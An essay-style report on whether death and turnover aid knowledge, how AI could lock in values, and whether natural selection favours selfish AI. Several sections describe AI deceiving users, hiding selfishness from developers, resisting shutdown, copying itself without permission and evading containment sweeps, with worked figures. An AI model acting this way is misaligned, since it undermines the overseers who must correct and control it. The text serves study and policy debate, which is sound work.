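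The result depends on consumers being able to exhaust local resources and on offspring staying fairly close to their parents. It disappeared when consumers spread so widely that the population was well mixed, or when resources were extremely plentiful.

Kowald and Kirkwood rebuilt the model and attributed the limited lifespans to the fact that consumers in the basic version can't move. A consumer that dies leaves behind grass, which can spread and give its relatives a path to new ground. When Kowald and Kirkwood let consumers move, the built-in death rate fell from about 0.13 per step to 0.02. With very wide movement, only new mutations seemed to keep it above zero. Werfel and colleagues had also tried versions with local movement and still found limited lifespans, so the two teams disagree about how much movement matters. Even if Werfel's team is right, a short life is beneficial in this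 model because it leaves food for distant descendants, which has nothing to do with learning.

Kowald and Kirkwood also tested a model that is closer to the question about knowledge. In this simulation, designed by André Martins, the environment changes so fast that every agent becomes less suited to it during its life. Agents with a maximum lifespan of 5 years wiped out agents with a maximum of 50, because useful mutations spread faster through short generations. When Kowald and Kirkwood kept the environment constant, the longer-lived agents won more than 95 percent of the contests. A short lifespan also stopped evolving when the agents reproduced sexually, because offspring could combine one parent's long life with the other's better genes.

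Kowald and Kirkwood consider such rapid change unrealistic for animals. But in the model, turnover does help when the world changes quickly and individuals can't adapt during their lives. People can adapt by learning, so how much they gain from turnover depends partly on how willing they are to change their minds.

### Does science advance when scientists die?

The physicist Max Planck doubted that scientists were very willing to change their minds. He wrote that a new scientific truth succeeds because "its opponents eventually die" and a generation grows up that is used to it. If he was right, scientists who never died would hold science back, however much they knew.

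Earlier researchers had found little evidence that established scientists are slower than newcomers to accept revolutionary theories. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, instead studied ordinary research, where nobody has an overwhelming new discovery and a leader's influence may matter more. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. Using software that compares the content of papers, they then found 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently worked.

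For comparison, the economists used 31,142 subfields linked to 5,809 eminent scientists who were still alive. They matched the papers that defined the subfields by journal, year, number of authors and citations, and matched the scientists by age. Activity in the two groups of subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths.

| Papers in the subfield, leaving out the star's own | Change after the star's death, relative to the comparison group |
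|---|---|
| By the star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| Total | +5.2%, but too imprecise to rule out no change |

Both effects grew over time, and after five years the extra papers by other scientists fully made up for the drop in the co-authors' output. Many of the extra papers were important. Among papers by people who had never worked with the star, the number in the most-cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't rise. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on more recent research and on ideas from outside it.

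Few of the stars had been in a position to keep anyone out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award American government research grants, and another three edited journals. The increase was larger where the star had been more eminent, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. They conclude that star scientists "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long".

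This only partly supports Planck. Most of the newcomers came from outside the subfield, and few were publishing for the first time, so they were hardly the new generation he described. Their papers also didn't overturn what the field believed. The benefit seems to have come from a dominant person leaving, and early retirement might have had much the same effect.

The study also can't show that science as a whole gained from these deaths. It doesn't count the papers the stars would have written had they lived, and the outsiders might have done equally good work in the fields they came from. It covers only the life sciences, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics. Their evidence about what keeps outsiders away is correlational. Turnover therefore has a benefit that partly offsets the burden of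 relearning Jones measured in inventors, but nobody knows how large that benefit is.

### What does mortality add to culture?

In *Time Without Death*, Liu (2026), a computer scientist at University College London, makes a broader claim for turnover. Liu argues that teaching, inheritance, tradition and much of human trust exist to deal with the losses and relearning that turnover causes. Machines that copy themselves avoid these problems, so they don't need these ways of dealing with them. Liu also borrows the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that newcomers can begin something new because they have to start again, which a model that starts with everything its predecessor knew never has to do.

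Liu tested part of this with simulated agents that tried to match a hidden string of zeros and ones by improving their guesses. Agents died and successors replaced them, under one of three rules:

- Under copying, the successor received the dead agent's skill in full, and nobody kept a shared record.
- Under loss, the skill disappeared, but the successor could read whatever earlier agents had put in a shared record of limited size.
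- Under the third rule, the successor started from nothing.

Skill built up over the generations under copying and under loss, but not when successors started from nothing. Individual agents ended up about equally good under copying (0.93) and loss (0.92). Liu then gave a group of untrained agents only the shared record. The group scored about 0.93 with the record from the population that had suffered losses. The record from the population that copied was empty, and with it the group scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

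Most of this difference follows from the design, since the copying agents never recorded anything, and Liu acknowledges that the result is "structural". In a further experiment, agents could evolve a tendency to keep records, though doing so put them at some disadvantage. On average, they kept no more records under loss than under copying. Recording helped only when the task was too hard to relearn in one lifetime, and even then the benefit appeared at one level of difficulty but not at a neighbouring one. So a mortal population needs records to preserve its knowledge, but that need alone doesn't lead its members to keep them.

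Today's AI systems also differ from Liu's copying agents because their developers keep training data, code and research papers outside the weights. Liu's experiment didn't measure originality, so it doesn't show whether ignorant newcomers have better ideas. Cook and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to that question, because some of their agents did better when each generation began with fresh weights.

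Liu also compared the simulation with real genealogies. Under copying, the correlation between an agent's status and its successor's was about 1.0, which means that rank hardly changed from one generation to the next. Among European nobles and their children it was about 0.39. Among Chinese elites it fell from about 0.55 under the Tang dynasty to 0.08 under the Qing, as examinations replaced inherited office. Between mathematicians and their doctoral students it was 0.05. The comparisons are rough, because status means titles or offices in some of the records and number of students in another, but they suggest that even hereditary aristocracies reshuffle their members far more than exact copying would.

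### Could minds that don't die fix values for good?

Human rulers have never been able to copy themselves. A dictator can choose an heir and write laws, but other people will eventually interpret those laws and may care about different things. If machines could preserve both the laws and the minds that interpret them, this might cause lock-in, a state in which values or institutions cannot be changed for a very long time.

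Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he counted this claim among the weakest points of his own case. In *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later gave a much fuller argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), which Forethought's list of Shulman's articles, *Carl Shulman*, dates to October 2022.

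They first argue that a computer can keep several copies of a description of someone's values and use them to correct one another. Suppose each bit in each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping during a year. If the computer compares three copies every year and keeps the majority value for each bit, the chance that it keeps a wrong value for a given bit is about 3 in a million. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100 million. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so they should be stored far apart.

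A constitution can keep its exact wording for centuries while new judges give it new meanings. But engineers could store an AI judge's weights along with the text. Ten thousand years later, their successors could start the same judge from the same state and ask it to decide a case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider using detailed simulations of human brains in a similar way.

The institution would also need workers. If AI systems could do everything needed to run and defend it, including repairing their own hardware, it would never have to recruit people with new ideas. The systems could check one another's decisions and restart any system whose goals had drifted from a stored version. With copies in many places, no local disaster would destroy them all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

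They claim that this would be technically feasible, but they don't predict it. AI systems would have to match people at essentially all the relevant work, and their developers would have to be able to give them the intended goals. The institution would also need enough power to defeat any rival, which it might get if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. Riedel's own definition, in *What is lock-in?*, requires a single decision-making agency at the highest level, with values that don't change over time. If several powers competed, one that never changed might lose to one that did.

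The condition about goals may be the hardest to meet, because exact copying would preserve a mistaken goal as faithfully as the intended one. The stored judge would also know nothing of the past ten thousand years, so somebody would have to explain the world to it before it could decide a case, and whoever wrote the explanation could influence the decision. Training the judge on recent history would remove the need for an explanation, but might change its values.

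### Renewal without loss

One reply to worries about stagnation is that machines can change without dying. A developer can retrain a model on new evidence, or replace it and keep the old weights. If an AI system came to dominate a field as a star scientist can, its developer could withdraw it for a few years, let other systems try different approaches, and still consult it when those systems got stuck. Retraining also deals with the situation in Martins' simulation, where a short life helped only because agents couldn't keep up with a changing world.

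This is a good answer to the claim that undying machines must stagnate, but replacing a model doesn't guarantee new ideas. A successor that learns from its predecessor's outputs can inherit its mistakes. And if a company replaces every copy with the same new model, none of the copies brings an outsider's perspective. The scientists who revived subfields after a star scientist's death had mostly done their earlier work outside those subfields. To get a similar effect with machines, developers would have to maintain several families of models with different training, which costs more than copying one.

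The reply also assumes that somebody will want the change. Liu points out that someone else always controls a machine's death, because an operator can cancel it, restore an earlier version or run a copy elsewhere. Nobody can do this for a person, so a dictator's death removes him even if his supporters object. An operator who likes what a model does can keep it running indefinitely. Companies such as Anthropic now make these decisions, largely based on cost.

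The decision would matter much more if a small group used AI to take power. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways this could happen, including AI systems with secret or open loyalty to the group, stronger surveillance, and systems that reliably pursue the bad values their developers meant them to have. Such a group could replace its machines at any time, but would have little reason to change what they valued. It could keep retraining them in science and engineering and test every successor for loyalty, so their knowledge would grow while their goals stayed the same.

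Human societies remove people from power through elections, term limits and retirement ages, as well as through death. These measures work only when the people in office can't cancel them. Similar rules could require operators to replace powerful AI systems regularly and let someone else choose the successors. A government would have to introduce such rules while it could still enforce them against the operators.

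## Does natural selection act on AI systems, and what does it favour?

In the broadest sense, natural selection already acts on AI systems, because operators repeatedly choose which models to copy and which to replace. What it favours depends on who controls the copying. Dog breeders produced obedient animals by breeding mainly obedient ones, whereas in the wild the genes that spread are those that are good at spreading. Scholars on both sides of the debate agree that AI systems evolving without human control would be dangerous. They disagree about whether commercial competition already makes AI systems evolve this way, and about how close these systems are to evolving unsupervised.

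### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions in 1970. Members of a population must differ (variation), new members must resemble the ones they came from (inheritance), and some variants must leave more copies than others (differential propagation). None of these conditions is specific to genes or living things. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three.

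AI models vary because companies train different ones and customers adapt them to different kinds of work. Selection cannot act among a thousand copies with the same weights, however, because they are identical. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that any lineage that copies itself perfectly no longer evolves. New variation has to come from further training, editing or merging, or from entirely new models. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that each of these adds to the variation that selection can act on.

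AI systems easily meet the condition of inheritance, because a successor only has to resemble its predecessor. A developer who trains a new model from random weights still reuses the architecture, data and training methods that worked before. Hendrycks also counts imitation as inheritance, so a trait can pass from one company's model to another's without anyone copying a file.

His example of differential propagation is the web browser. Users left Internet Explorer because it was slow and failed on many websites, and Microsoft issued its last version in 2022. Microsoft's next browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome, so Chrome's design spread through a competitor as well as through users.

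Some authors deny that any of this is evolution. *Self-Concern Across Scales* holds that AI agents have no heritable mutations and no fitness, and that engineers who simulate evolution choose what counts as success. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* says that to evolve into humans' successors, computers would have to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. Both objections require more than Lewontin did. His conditions apply whether a person or a predator does the selecting, so they can show that AI systems evolve, but not what they will evolve into.

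### How fast can a small advantage spread?

Suppose 1 percent of the AI agents doing some job are a new variant, and in each round of copying the variant multiplies 10 percent faster than the rest. The ratio of the variant to the others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 every round. The variant reaches half the population when 1.1ⁿ = 99, so:

**n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.2**

It therefore passes the halfway mark in round 49, which takes seven weeks at one round a day. A gene with the same advantage in people, whose generations last about 25 years, would need about 1,200 years.

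Hendrycks also says that the number of generations matters, not the time they take. He imagines AI systems passing through many generations in minutes, but model generations are currently far slower. If a developer needs a year to replace a model, 49 rounds take 49 years. Rounds can be much shorter for things that are easy to change, such as an agent's instructions, its notes or a small adjustment to its weights.

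The calculation also works for any advantage that helps the variant spread, such as making fewer mistakes or hiding them better.

### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks hiding mistakes is the sort of trait that will spread. His argument has four steps:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on them.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will wear down safety measures, so selection will shape the surviving AI systems more than anyone's intentions do.
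3. Natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour.
4. The circumstances that make altruism pay among animals are unlikely to make AI systems altruistic towards people.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. If they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. An agent can be selfish in this sense without bad intentions. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made a lion care for every cub would leave fewer copies of itself and die out. By this definition, an AI system that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, whatever its designers intended.

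Two companies whose AI agents run their marketing illustrate the second step. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent never to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first one's options and a few more. If it uses the extra options well, its owner will earn more, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects the same pressure to favour agents that are hard to switch off. An agent that a company depends on for its daily operations is more likely to be running in ten years than one it can easily remove.

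His historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand and control. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing against itself, which made it more capable but made its decisions harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the resulting systems became more selfish.

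The fourth step concerns exceptions to selfishness in nature. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and others who are likely to return the favour. AI systems share no genes with people, and a far more capable system might gain little from people's help.

Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could reduce competition enough to prevent this outcome. He also compares AI systems with people in speed, memory and ease of copying, which raises the separate question of whether the two compete as species do. His argument that selection favours selfish AI systems doesn't depend on that comparison, because it concerns which AI systems outcompete others.

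### Domesticated or feral?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems undergo natural selection by Lewontin's broad definition. But they argue that Hendrycks, who starts from that definition, draws conclusions that are true only of blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. Pet dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, yet breeders made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding.

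Boudry and Friederich describe the difference using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces. Godfrey-Smith treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree, judged by how closely something resembles the standard cases along several dimensions. A typical computer virus, for example, is only a marginal case because it copies itself without mutating. The table shows three dimensions on which Boudry and Friederich place AI far from ordinary biological evolution.

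| Dimension | Typical evolution in the wild | Development of AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small mutations and recombinations | Often large redesigns |
| Source of inherited traits | A small number of parents | Also rival companies' systems and older designs |
| Selection | Nobody plans it | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

They consider the last row the most important. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only a partial case because most choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making varied copies of itself.

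Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could want lethal AI, but in these cases the danger comes from what the breeder or army wants.

Boudry and Friederich also dispute the claim that market competition must erode safety. Aviation became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced standards and accidents were expensive. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that AI has far more uses than aviation, which makes its failures harder to anticipate, and that its engineers understand it less well than aircraft engineers understand planes. But they argue that many uses will bring many kinds of test, and that people successfully bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing any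 genetics, although they produced some poisonous potatoes.

The comparison with airlines is weakest where customers can't see the failure. A plane crash is obvious, but a customer may not be able to tell good advice from advice that only sounds good. Hendrycks's worry about systems that merely appear useful is therefore hard to dismiss, even if people make every choice.

Selection by developers can outweigh selection by the market even when detection is imperfect, provided deceptive variants don't get better at avoiding it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that these variants please customers and so multiply 10 percent faster per round, but developers find and delete some of them after every round. If developers delete one in ten, the variants' relative growth is 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and they slowly disappear. If developers delete one in eleven, the variants' share stays constant. If they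 delete only one in twenty, relative growth is 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, and the variants still reach half the population, but in 105 rounds instead of 49.

An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness to survive. Boudry and Friederich call this reasoning nearly circular, because a system would have to be selfish already to have that motive. A Darwinian version of the argument would need many generations of AI systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and reacting. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this. They set aside the separate argument from instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gain power.

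Boudry and Friederich concede that they would expect AI systems to fight for survival and resist being switched off if the systems reproduced on their own and competed for many generations. They call this going feral, after domestic animals that escape and breed freely. It could happen by accident or because somebody set it up deliberately. Even then, they think sufficiently intelligent machines might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. Evolution would then be a poor guide to the machines' goals, but the machines could still be dangerous.

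### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the journal PNAS that this reply is too reassuring. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, concerns AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, copying and selection happen without people deciding on them, so variants that do well in their surroundings spread.

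Breeding is already a common research method. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of the paper's examples, including Promptbreeder, which improves the instructions given to a language model through repeated variation and selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to rewrite it, and tests whether the new version is better. This process can make the system better at writing code, and therefore better at making further improvements.

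Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such methods are moving towards an ecosystem scenario, even though people still choose the tests. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) also finds that human intervention is gradually decreasing in research on agents that evolve together, but it finds only limited work in which the mechanism of evolution changes along with the agents.

The best evidence about ecosystem scenarios comes from Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Small programs copied themselves in a computer's shared memory and competed for space and processing time. Ray set no goal for them. Parasites soon evolved that exploited neighbouring programs to do the demanding work of copying. The hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Later, cooperative programs appeared, and cheats invaded them.

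A later system, Avida, kept each program in its own protected memory and rewarded it for logic tasks. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) contrasts these externally defined rewards with Tierra's spontaneous parasitism. In Avida experiments, conflict between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex programs.

Tierra shows that exploitation can evolve among programs without intelligence or intentions. It is weaker evidence about modern AI, because its programs did almost nothing except copy themselves, whereas a company keeps a language model only if it does useful work. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry nevertheless conclude that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Their example is the rabies virus, which changes the behaviour of far more intelligent mammals in ways that help it spread. *Robot Evolution* had also argued earlier that robots could do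 serious harm with only an animal's intelligence.

### Inheriting what others have learned

Machine evolution could also be much faster than biological evolution, because AI systems can pass on traits they acquire. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built at the forge, though the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought such traits could be inherited. If the hospital's model from the earlier example learns how a scanner writes dates, engineers can train this into the weights, and every later copy starts with it. Non-generational knowledge of this kind can therefore serve as the machines' equivalent of genes.

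AI systems can also acquire parts that already work, by adopting code from a public library or combining their weights with those of another model. Bacteria sometimes do something similar when they take resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, so they don't need the right mutation to arise in their own line. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw this comparison, according to The Brighter Side of News.

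Both sides use this fact but draw different conclusions from it. Boudry and Friederich say that widespread borrowing tangles the lines of descent and makes natural selection a less useful explanation. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that it makes evolving AI faster and harder to control. Both claims can be true. *Self-Replicating Language Models* suggests that a lineage which inherits what it acquires should count as self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution, but reclassifying the lineage would not slow it down.

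### Why imperfect containment breeds evasion

If an AI system began to spread without permission, attempts to remove it could make it harder to remove. Antibiotics have this effect on bacteria because the resistant ones tend to survive and produce the next generation.

Suppose a million unauthorised copies are running, and 100 of them are good at hiding. A sweep deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only 90 percent of those that hide, leaving 9,999 ordinary copies and 10 hidden ones. If the survivors then multiply back to a million, about one copy in 1,000 is good at hiding, up from one in 10,000. Each further sweep also raises the ratio of hiding copies to ordinary ones tenfold, so the two groups are about equal after four sweeps, and hiding copies outnumber ordinary ones by about ten to one after five.

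Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that any control less than 100 percent effective will select for the ability to evade it. This is true, but imperfect control can still succeed. In the example, the hidden copies have to multiply tenfold between sweeps to keep up their numbers. If the sweeps come too quickly for that, both kinds die out. The danger is that a copy with a better way of hiding might appear before that happens, which becomes more likely the longer the others survive.

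### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry answered in a PNAS commentary and made the same case at greater length on his own site. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied in July 2026. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as breeding.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and change them. *Evolvable AI* compares this to ecology rather than animal husbandry, because many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which variants spread. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that domestication was always decentralised. Thousands of medieval farmers chose which crops to replant, and dog breeders selected for many different traits. Having many breeders should therefore make AI systems less likely to all evolve towards one selfish type. This is a good argument when breeders want different things, but if nearly all of them want AI systems that hold people's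 attention, their separate choices will push the systems in the same direction.

*Evolvable AI* also warns that a company may select for docility, but online platforms may then select for engagement and attackers for the ability to cause harm. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive, and attributes the harm to people's motives rather than blind evolution. He is right about the cause. It matters less to the victims, but it affects the remedy, because a government can regulate companies but not mutations.

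Another dispute is whether selecting AI systems for intelligence makes them harder to control. Farmers could breed cows for more milk without making them harder to control, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is what has let humans stay in charge. Boudry answers that chess programs have long surpassed every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is a poor test of what happens when developers select general agents that can write code and use other people's computers.

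Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it comes from evolution or from training. They fear that systems could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with inherited variation. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that current models only appear to deceive, because they continue the kinds of stories people write. A moth that mimics another species leaves more offspring as a result, but a released model gains nothing comparable by deceiving its user. This supports his claim that evolution didn't produce the behaviour. However, people who act on a false answer can still be harmed, whatever produced it, and if users came to prefer models that misled them pleasantly, those models would gain a comparable benefit from deception.

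The two sides also disagree about testing. Müller and colleagues say that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that dog breeders have always judged dogs by their behaviour. This comparison is less reassuring because an AI system can be copied many times. A failure that happens once in a million uses has only about a 1 percent chance of showing up in 10,000 tests, but it will happen about 1,000 times if copies of the system are used a billion times.

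Müller and colleagues cite reports of AI systems copying themselves without being instructed to. They say this is not yet a result of evolution but could lead to it. Their original paper had asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas people had controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them, and that they meant people knew the routes by which such diseases arise and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and says it will be equally hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble.

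Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want governments to act before the evidence is complete, because the possible harm includes the collapse of human society. Boudry points out that precaution can also do harm. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which he says led to many avoidable deaths and illnesses. But he accepts that irreversible catastrophes may justify a special rule, so the dispute depends less on the principle than on how likely each side thinks the catastrophe is.

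They come closest to agreement on self-replicating agents. Boudry supports a ban on releasing them and expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He thinks the result would probably resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems hunting down the feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But parasites always need living hosts, and feral AI systems would need people only for as long as people maintained their hardware.

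A reader of Boudry's essay saw another reason for hope in feral dogs, which are still friendlier than wolves because they descend from animals that people bred. Feral AI systems might also keep some of their docility. How long this lasted would depend on how much docility slowed their spread. If losing it gave a variant a 10 percent advantage, the earlier calculation suggests that docile systems could become a minority within 49 rounds.

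### Controlling reproduction

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to prevent an ecosystem scenario by keeping the reproduction of AI systems under central human control. That control must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The Brighter Side of News lists more specific proposals. A person would have to approve an AI system before it could deploy itself or run on its own servers. Developers would record where added modules and merged weights came from, and someone would review them. Routine tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. The proposals also include licences, staged releases and audits.

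Complete central control would be hard to achieve, since nobody can recall a file of weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. It would also give enormous power to the controller, who could decide which AI systems reproduced and so would be well placed to lock in particular values. Having several independent bodies enforce the rules would reduce this risk, but it would be further from the recommended central control.

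Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but too vague for regulators. They want an assessment that asks whether an AI system has the parts needed to evolve, and they name five properties to check:

- whether it can create new copies of itself
- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
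- whether it can change these, for example by rewriting them or merging models
- whether rewards, market success or evasion of controls determine which versions continue
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computing, robots or the workings of institutions

The hospital's model with a notes file has inheritance, because later sessions use the notes, and variation, because it can rewrite them. But it can't spread by itself if only the hospital's engineers can start new copies. Giving it permission to rent computers would change that without changing its weights or its score on any ordinary test, so the assessment is a useful addition to tests of ability.

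Rana and Singh also propose that developers keep lineage records showing where each system's instructions, memories, tools and merged weights came from. Release would depend on fixed conditions, including that a system must not buy cloud computing on its own, must not deploy itself unsupervised and must pass shutdown tests. Rana and Singh call these conditions measurable thresholds, but most are prohibitions. An inspector can easily check a prohibition, but the proposal doesn't specify how much variation or selection is acceptable in a system that people supervise only part of the time.

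### Can machines evolve if their knowledge never dies?

Selection changes a population by replacing some members with others. In the argument from non-generational knowledge, machines have an advantage because they escape the losses of generational turnover. It is hard to see how selection could shape machines without turnover, so this argument seems to conflict with the claim that selection acts on them.

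Both claims can be true if the carriers are replaced and the knowledge is kept. Similarly, organisms die but their genes can last for millions of years. A bird's chicks inherit its genes, but its knowledge of where the local cats hunt is lost when it dies unless other birds have learned it. An AI developer, by contrast, can put what one model learned into its successor, then shut down every copy of the old model without losing that knowledge. Selection doesn't require a shutdown while spare computers are available, because a variant that multiplies faster gains a larger share of the running copies even if the others continue to run.

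However, exact preservation leaves no variation, so a lineage can evolve only if something changes its weights. New training can do this, but it can also overwrite old knowledge, as it did in the network that predicted parcel deliveries. Developers can keep the old knowledge by archiving the old version and changing a copy. An archived model takes no part in selection, though, so archiving preserves its knowledge but not its influence.

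The same reasoning makes it difficult to combine the common fear that one set of values will be locked in with the common fear that AI systems will evolve to be selfish. In the lock-in scenario, an institution that restored every drifting system from a stored version would remove the variation that selection needs, so its machines couldn't evolve towards selfishness while this correction worked. If AI systems were evolving freely, one fixed set of values would be unlikely to last for millions of years.

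Selection can also destroy knowledge that doesn't help a system spread. Tierra's parasites lacked part of the copying machinery and depended on hosts that still had it. An AI variant might similarly lose its medical knowledge and so be able to run on cheaper computers. If this let it multiply 10 percent faster, it could outnumber the full version within 49 rounds, and the running systems as a group would then contain less medical knowledge.

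In a breeder scenario, a developer who noticed the loss could restore an archived version, but nobody would be responsible for keeping an archive in an ecosystem scenario. Storage costs money, and Liu's simulated agents didn't keep more records merely because their population needed them. A lineage that deleted its old versions to make room for more running copies would probably spread faster than one that kept them, at least until it needed something it had deleted.

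## Do humans and AI systems compete as species do?

Humans and AI systems compete for things such as electricity, land, water and paid work. They don't yet compete as two species do, because people decide how many machines to build, and machines have no use for most of what keeps people alive. But according to ecological theory, a competitor that needs only a small part of what another species needs can still drive it out by growing large enough.

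### Gause's test tubes

A species' niche is the set of conditions it lives in and resources it uses. According to the competitive exclusion principle, two species that depend on the same limited resource can't coexist forever in constant conditions, because the one with an advantage gradually takes all of it. Ecologists also call this Gause's law, after the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause.

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause described growing two single-celled species, *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*, in small tubes. He replaced the liquid every day and added a fixed amount of bacteria for food. In one series, grown separately, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. Both received the same amount of food, so a unit of *P. caudatum* needed about 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia* (105/64).

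When Gause put them together, both grew until the fifth day, when the tubes held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Together they needed as much food as 106 units of *P. aurelia* (65 + 25 × 1.64), which was everything he gave them. After that, one could grow only at the other's expense, and *P. aurelia* eventually displaced *P. caudatum* completely. Gause took out a tenth of the culture every day to count the cells, which kept freeing food, and *P. aurelia* probably won because it multiplied faster and took more of that food. Without these removals, any mixture that used up the food would have been stable.

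Which species has the advantage depends on the conditions. *The influence of biologically conditioned media* (Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov, 1934) reported other experiments in which *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better. A third species, *P. bursaria*, could live alongside *P. caudatum*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* explains that *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast, while the other two ate mainly floating bacteria.

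The competitive exclusion principle has many apparent exceptions in nature. Many species of plankton share the same patch of sea, although they all live on sunlight and a few dissolved minerals. Ecologists have suggested that conditions change before any species can eliminate the others, or that predators limit the most common ones. An ecologist can nearly always find some difference between two species that coexist and call it a difference in niche, so the principle is hard to refute outside a laboratory.

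Competitive exclusion is also easy to misapply, because it requires a limited resource. In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, the chemist Ugo Bardi says that humans have had no competitors in the niche of "symbol-manipulating creatures" since the Neanderthals disappeared, and that AI systems have now entered it. But thinking doesn't run out, since a machine that solves an equation leaves just as many equations for people to solve. The electricity that thinking uses and the wages it earns are limited.

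### A small overlap and a growing competitor

Ecologists usually describe competition with equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. Let H be the number of humans and M the number of machines. Their carrying capacities, K₁ and K₂, are the numbers the environment could support if the other side were absent. Each machine takes a fraction *a* of what a human needs, and each human takes a fraction *b* of what a machine needs. Their maximum growth rates are r₁ and r₂.

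**rate of change of H = r₁H × (1 − (H + aM)/K₁)**

**rate of change of M = r₂M × (1 − (M + bH)/K₂)**

For stable coexistence, as LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation* explains, each side must be able to recover from very low numbers while the other is at full capacity. If a few humans face K₂ units of machines, the human bracket is about 1 − aK₂/K₁, which is positive only if K₁ is greater than aK₂. The same reasoning applies to machines, so the condition is:

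**K₁ > aK₂ and K₂ > bK₁**

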